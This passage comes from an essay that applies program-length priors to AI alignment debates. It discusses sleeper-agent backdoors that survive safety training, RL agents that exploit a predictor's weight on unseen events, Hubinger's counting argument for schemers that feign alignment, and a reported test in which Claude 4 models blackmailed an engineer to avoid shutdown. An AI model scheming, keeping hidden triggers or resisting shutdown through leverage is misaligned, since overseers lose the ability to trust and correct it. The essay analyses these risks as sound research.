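| 999,999 | 2^999,699 to 1 | 2^70 to 1 |

Coin tossing loses a factor of two at every step, while the switching program loses nothing until g and f first give different answers.

A factor of 2^70 is large, so Solomonoff induction gives a high probability to f continuing. The odds are less lopsided once we add up all the possible switches. The weights of all programs g add up to at most 1, so the programs that switch at that step, whatever they do next, together have up to about a millionth of f's weight. The switch could also come later. The self-delimiting code from the first section uses about log n + 2 log log n bits for the number n, so the total weight of all switches after step N is proportional to 1/log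 N. After a million steps without a change, the weight on a later change is therefore half what it was after a thousand steps.

A program can also behave differently depending on some feature of the input, such as whether a picture was taken indoors. If that feature takes ten bits to specify, the programs that match f on outdoor pictures but do something else on indoor ones have a combined weight of up to a thousandth of f's. Labelled indoor pictures reduce that share at once, but more outdoor pictures never do.

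These penalties apply only to rival programs that contain f. The add instruction of the 8-bit processor described earlier gets large sums wrong, but it is shorter than a program for correct addition. It needs no instruction to switch behaviour, because it computes the training answers by a different method from f.

Researchers can train switches into networks. In the comments on the essay, Hubinger cited his *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to behave badly in response to a trigger and then gave them safety training. Small models lost the hidden behaviour and large ones kept it. Hubinger first wrote that this disproved the idea that training removes deceptive reasoning. After a critic pointed out that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, he allowed that "disprove" was perhaps too strong. The experiment is good evidence that further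 training can leave a switch in place, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would create one.

### A policy that waits for something new

A tiny weight on a switch can matter if another part of the system searches for it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this danger in the usual method of training chatbots. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original predictor. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average number of bits of evidence an observer would get from the agent's actions that they were chosen by the agent and not the predictor. Behaviour to which the predictor gives a very low probability is supposed to stay unlikely.

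In their theorem, the predictor is Solomonoff induction applied to the actions of trusted humans, and the agent's reward differs somewhat from what its designers want. Let E be any event that has not happened yet. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the predictor's mixture and add instructions to follow a policy with near-maximal reward once E has happened.
2. These instructions take a fixed number of bits, enough to describe the reward, the event, a search over policies and one number that the search needs.
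3. Because E has never happened, the original program and the altered one have made identical predictions, so the data leave their odds unchanged.
4. If the instructions take 100 bits, the predictor gives the switch at least about 2^-100 of its weight. The agent can then make the switch for certain, and its total penalty over its whole lifetime is at most about 100 bits.

The trusted humans might never do anything of the kind, but the predictor still assigns it some probability. More data about them helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

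They also trained an agent with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, as the predictor. The model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They note that the experiment doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward have short descriptions, an assumption the full argument needs. They propose replacing the predictor with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run that version at scale.

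### Many goals with a short description in common

The most disputed forecast based on program length is about the goals of future models. Hubinger gave a calculation in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He assumed that a model consists of a world model, a procedure that searches for good actions, and an objective for that search. Every candidate needs the same world model and search procedure, so candidates differ in length only because their objectives do.

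An aligned model behaves well because it wants what its developers want, a schemer because good behaviour will help it pursue some other long-term objective later. Hubinger uses three lengths:

- *a* bits describe the simplest aligned objective.
- *l* bits are enough to say that the objective is a long-term one.
- *l + b* bits describe one particular long-term objective completely.

Hubinger assumes that l < a < l + b. Suppose that a is 50 bits, l is 40 and b is 30. The aligned objective has a weight of 2^-50. Any particular long-term objective takes 70 bits and has a weight of 2^-70, about a million times less. But there are 2^30 (roughly a billion) ways to fill in the last 30 bits, and on his assumptions all of them produce schemers. Their combined weight is 2^-40, which is 1,024 times the weight of the aligned objective.

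The coding theorem doesn't prevent this. It implies that a single function can't get a large weight from long programs unless it also has a short one. But the billion schemers are different functions, because they pursue different things once they are free to, and a class of functions can have far more weight than its simplest member. On the five-bit machine from the 2024 dispute, 0000 has nine strings and each of the 14 non-constant tables has only one, but together those tables have 14. The probability of a class therefore depends on how many members it has as well as on the weight of each.

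The same calculation correctly counts against overfitting. The programs that memorize the addition problems all contain the stored answers, which are far longer than the addition program, so their combined prior probability is lower than the addition program's however many of them there are. Hubinger can therefore reject the parody argument about overfitting and still accept the argument about scheming.

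A schemer, by contrast, works out the right answers from its world model, as an aligned model would, instead of storing them. It also doesn't need an instruction to change its behaviour at some later step because, as Carlsmith points out in his reply, it seeks the same goal in training and afterwards.

Hubinger endorsed the reasoning but not the specific values of a, l and b, and he accepted that someone could dispute whether l is less than a. He guessed that even a complete long-term objective is shorter than the simplest aligned one, in which case the prior would favour schemers without any counting.

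### Ten bits either way

Nobody has measured any of these lengths in a network. The example shows how sensitive the result is to them.

| Change to the example | Weight of schemers against non-schemers |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,024 to 1 |
| Only one long-term objective in 1,024 leads to good behaviour in training | 1 to 1 |
| There are 1,024 more non-scheming objectives of 50 bits each | about 1 to 1 |
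| The simplest aligned objective takes 30 bits | 1 to 1,024 |
| Scheming needs 20 extra bits of planning machinery | 1 to 1,024 |

Greenblatt objected that Hubinger had allowed for only one objective that does well in training without being long-term. A model may represent many things that correlate closely with reward, and could pursue any of them. Such a model would not be exactly aligned, but it might be safe in practice, for instance if its objective concerned only the current task. Hubinger agreed, and said he had chosen the simplest version that could be written down precisely.

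Given Greenblatt's point, the calculation has to compare long-term objectives as a class with short-term objectives as a class. Long-term objectives still have one advantage, because most short-term goals would cause bad performance in training. A model whose only goal was to write about owls, for example, would do badly at arithmetic. Hubinger's argument needs almost every long-term goal to lead to good behaviour in training. That requires the model to understand its training well and to recognise that doing well there would advance its goal.

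The lengths also depend on what the model has already learned. One commenter argued that an objective's simplicity should be measured relative to the model's own picture of the world. Otherwise, developers could make scheming much less likely just by collecting their training text with a simpler rule, such as taking every page linked on Reddit with more than three upvotes, and the commenter found it very implausible that this would work. The background tape in Ebtekar and colleagues' version of Solomonoff induction expresses the same idea. If a model was trained on a lot of text about helpfulness, a short pointer to that concept might be enough, and a could then be smaller than l.

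Program length doesn't measure running time either. A schemer has to keep working out what good behaviour looks like and whether it is time to stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks this extra work matters more than any benefit from having a simpler goal. How much it matters depends on how heavily running time is penalized. Under Filan and colleagues' speed prior, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program, so the schemers in the example would have to run 1,024 times as long to lose their advantage. Networks have a stricter limit, because a fixed number of layers limits how many steps they can perform in sequence. Belrose and Pope argue that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to build.

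Hubinger wrote that he usually prefers priors that limit computation, and that using them generally doesn't change his conclusion. If he is right that the limit on computation matters less in larger networks, the objection gets weaker as models grow. It is also weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can take many more computational steps.

Belrose and Pope add that networks favour smooth functions, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This objection is weak for language models, which already reverse their answers when someone adds "not" to a question.

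### What success against overfitting tells us

Carlsmith relies more on a looser "hazy counting argument", which doesn't involve bits. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope reply that an equally hazy argument predicts overfitting. Carlsmith agrees, but doubts that the argument's failure in that case tells us much about scheming.

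He extends his example of Bob, who lives in a city with far more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent last weekend playing golf. Counting venues would have misled us about how he spent his weekend, but that gives us little reason to change our minds about where he ate.

To apply the lesson to schemers, someone would have to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. "Behaves the same on training and test data" doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate because it is the usual explanation for why networks don't overfit, but whether schemers are simple is the point in dispute. Carlsmith finds the simplicity arguments for scheming weak, and says that direct evidence about what training favours would matter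 far more than any count.

This leaves a wide range of defensible probabilities. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the overfitting argument can't justify a figure that low by itself, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. Their case has to rest on their claims about how networks learn.

### Is there a definite algorithm inside a network?

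Hubinger's calculation counts algorithms, which makes sense only if a trained network runs one particular algorithm. In the comments, Belrose denied that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network runs, beyond its weights and the function they compute. If she is right, the proportion of algorithms that scheme is not a meaningful quantity. A counting argument could instead use the proportion of weight settings that fit the training data and behave dangerously elsewhere, which would still be meaningful, but nobody knows how to estimate it.

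Researchers have found a definite algorithm in at least one network, the small transformer that adds numbers by treating them as angles. They have had less success with large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term plan to understand networks' mechanisms fully towards work that helps with safety sooner. These changes don't show that large models lack definite algorithms, but no one can currently identify a large model's objective from its internals and count the bits needed to specify it.

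The calculation also assumes that the objective is a separate part, a slot that many different goals can fill. Belrose and Pope think such a slot would be inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its current one. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a name people give to patterns in the resulting behaviour.

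They also argue that an explicit objective might have little influence. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever, but wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. The example is a good warning against reading too much into the word "objective", although a search that only picks from a list of suggestions is much weaker than the planning that worries Hubinger.

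John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts. Evolution shaped whole organisms, and they turned out very modular. Carlsmith's counterexample was a person who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. The person has a representation of the goal and of how the ticket serves it, and an explanation of the purchase that left this out would be incomplete.

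Wentworth thought a good version of the counting argument would be based on compression or singular learning theory. A general-purpose search procedure can solve a broad range of problems, so it might be shorter than the many special tricks it replaces. Training would then find it for the same reason that it finds rules instead of memorized answers. One of the essay's authors called this argument confused and asked for a rigorous definition of search. Wentworth conceded that nobody understood search or the biases of networks well enough to make the argument formal, and he doubted, with low confidence, that such a procedure would save space in current architectures. Bushnaq's later bound formally links volume in weight space to loss, but it doesn't show that short programs have large volumes, which Wentworth's version would need.

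Belrose granted that Solomonoff induction might lead to something like scheming. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested that some short programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might predict our data accurately for a long time to influence us later. Belrose took this as a reason not to use Solomonoff induction as a model of deep learning. That inference assumes we know that networks don't scheme, which good behaviour in training can't establish. A better reason to set Christiano's scenario aside is that a network of fixed size is too small to simulate a world. This reason doesn't apply to Hubinger's calculation, which needs only a world model of the kind any capable system would have.

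### How alignment training carries over in practice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas unlike their safety training, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned from text in its first stage of training. They thought it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

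They then compared several kinds of further training. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
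| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the practice dilemmas did, yet it achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

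Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show even more directly how much the result of training depends on what a model has already learned. They gave models different documents about how they should behave, then the same alignment training. The alignment data fitted two sets of values, and which set a model adopted depended on the documents it had been given earlier.

These results illustrate why data alone can't determine what a model will do on inputs unlike that data. But the prior involved is a set of expectations that the model learned from text, rather than the universal prior. Developers can change those expectations by adding more text.

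Program length can explain these results afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict them. The explanation is that a transcript of a refusal fits the rule "refuse in scenes like this" as well as it fits a general set of principles, while a transcript that gives reasons makes the narrow rule less plausible. To predict the results, someone would have had to work out which rule was shorter for a network that had already read a large part of the internet, and nobody had done so. If the plain refusals had generalized well, a supporter of the theory could have explained that too, by saying that "refuse" is a very short program.

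The theorem by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to a forecast. It implies that a predictor of trusted behaviour does not rule out very different behaviour in new situations, and Claude 4 did behave differently with tools than in chats. But the theorem concerns simple policies that maximize reward, while Claude acted out a familiar plot. The results also don't fit Hubinger's description of a schemer, because the models often explained their blackmail openly and the goals they were protecting came from the test's instructions.

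Better behaviour after training doesn't refute Hubinger's calculation either, because a schemer would also behave well in a test that it recognized. He said in 2024 that scheming was unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and that he worried most about later stages of training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub), he judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Both opinions are compatible with his calculation, but the calculation doesn't account for what a model was trained to do, so it can't explain why one stage of training should be more dangerous than another.

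Developers still can't reliably make such forecasts. Lindsey says safety work needs interpretability partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. *Returning to ARC* describes the available tools for controlling how models generalize as very crude. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings.
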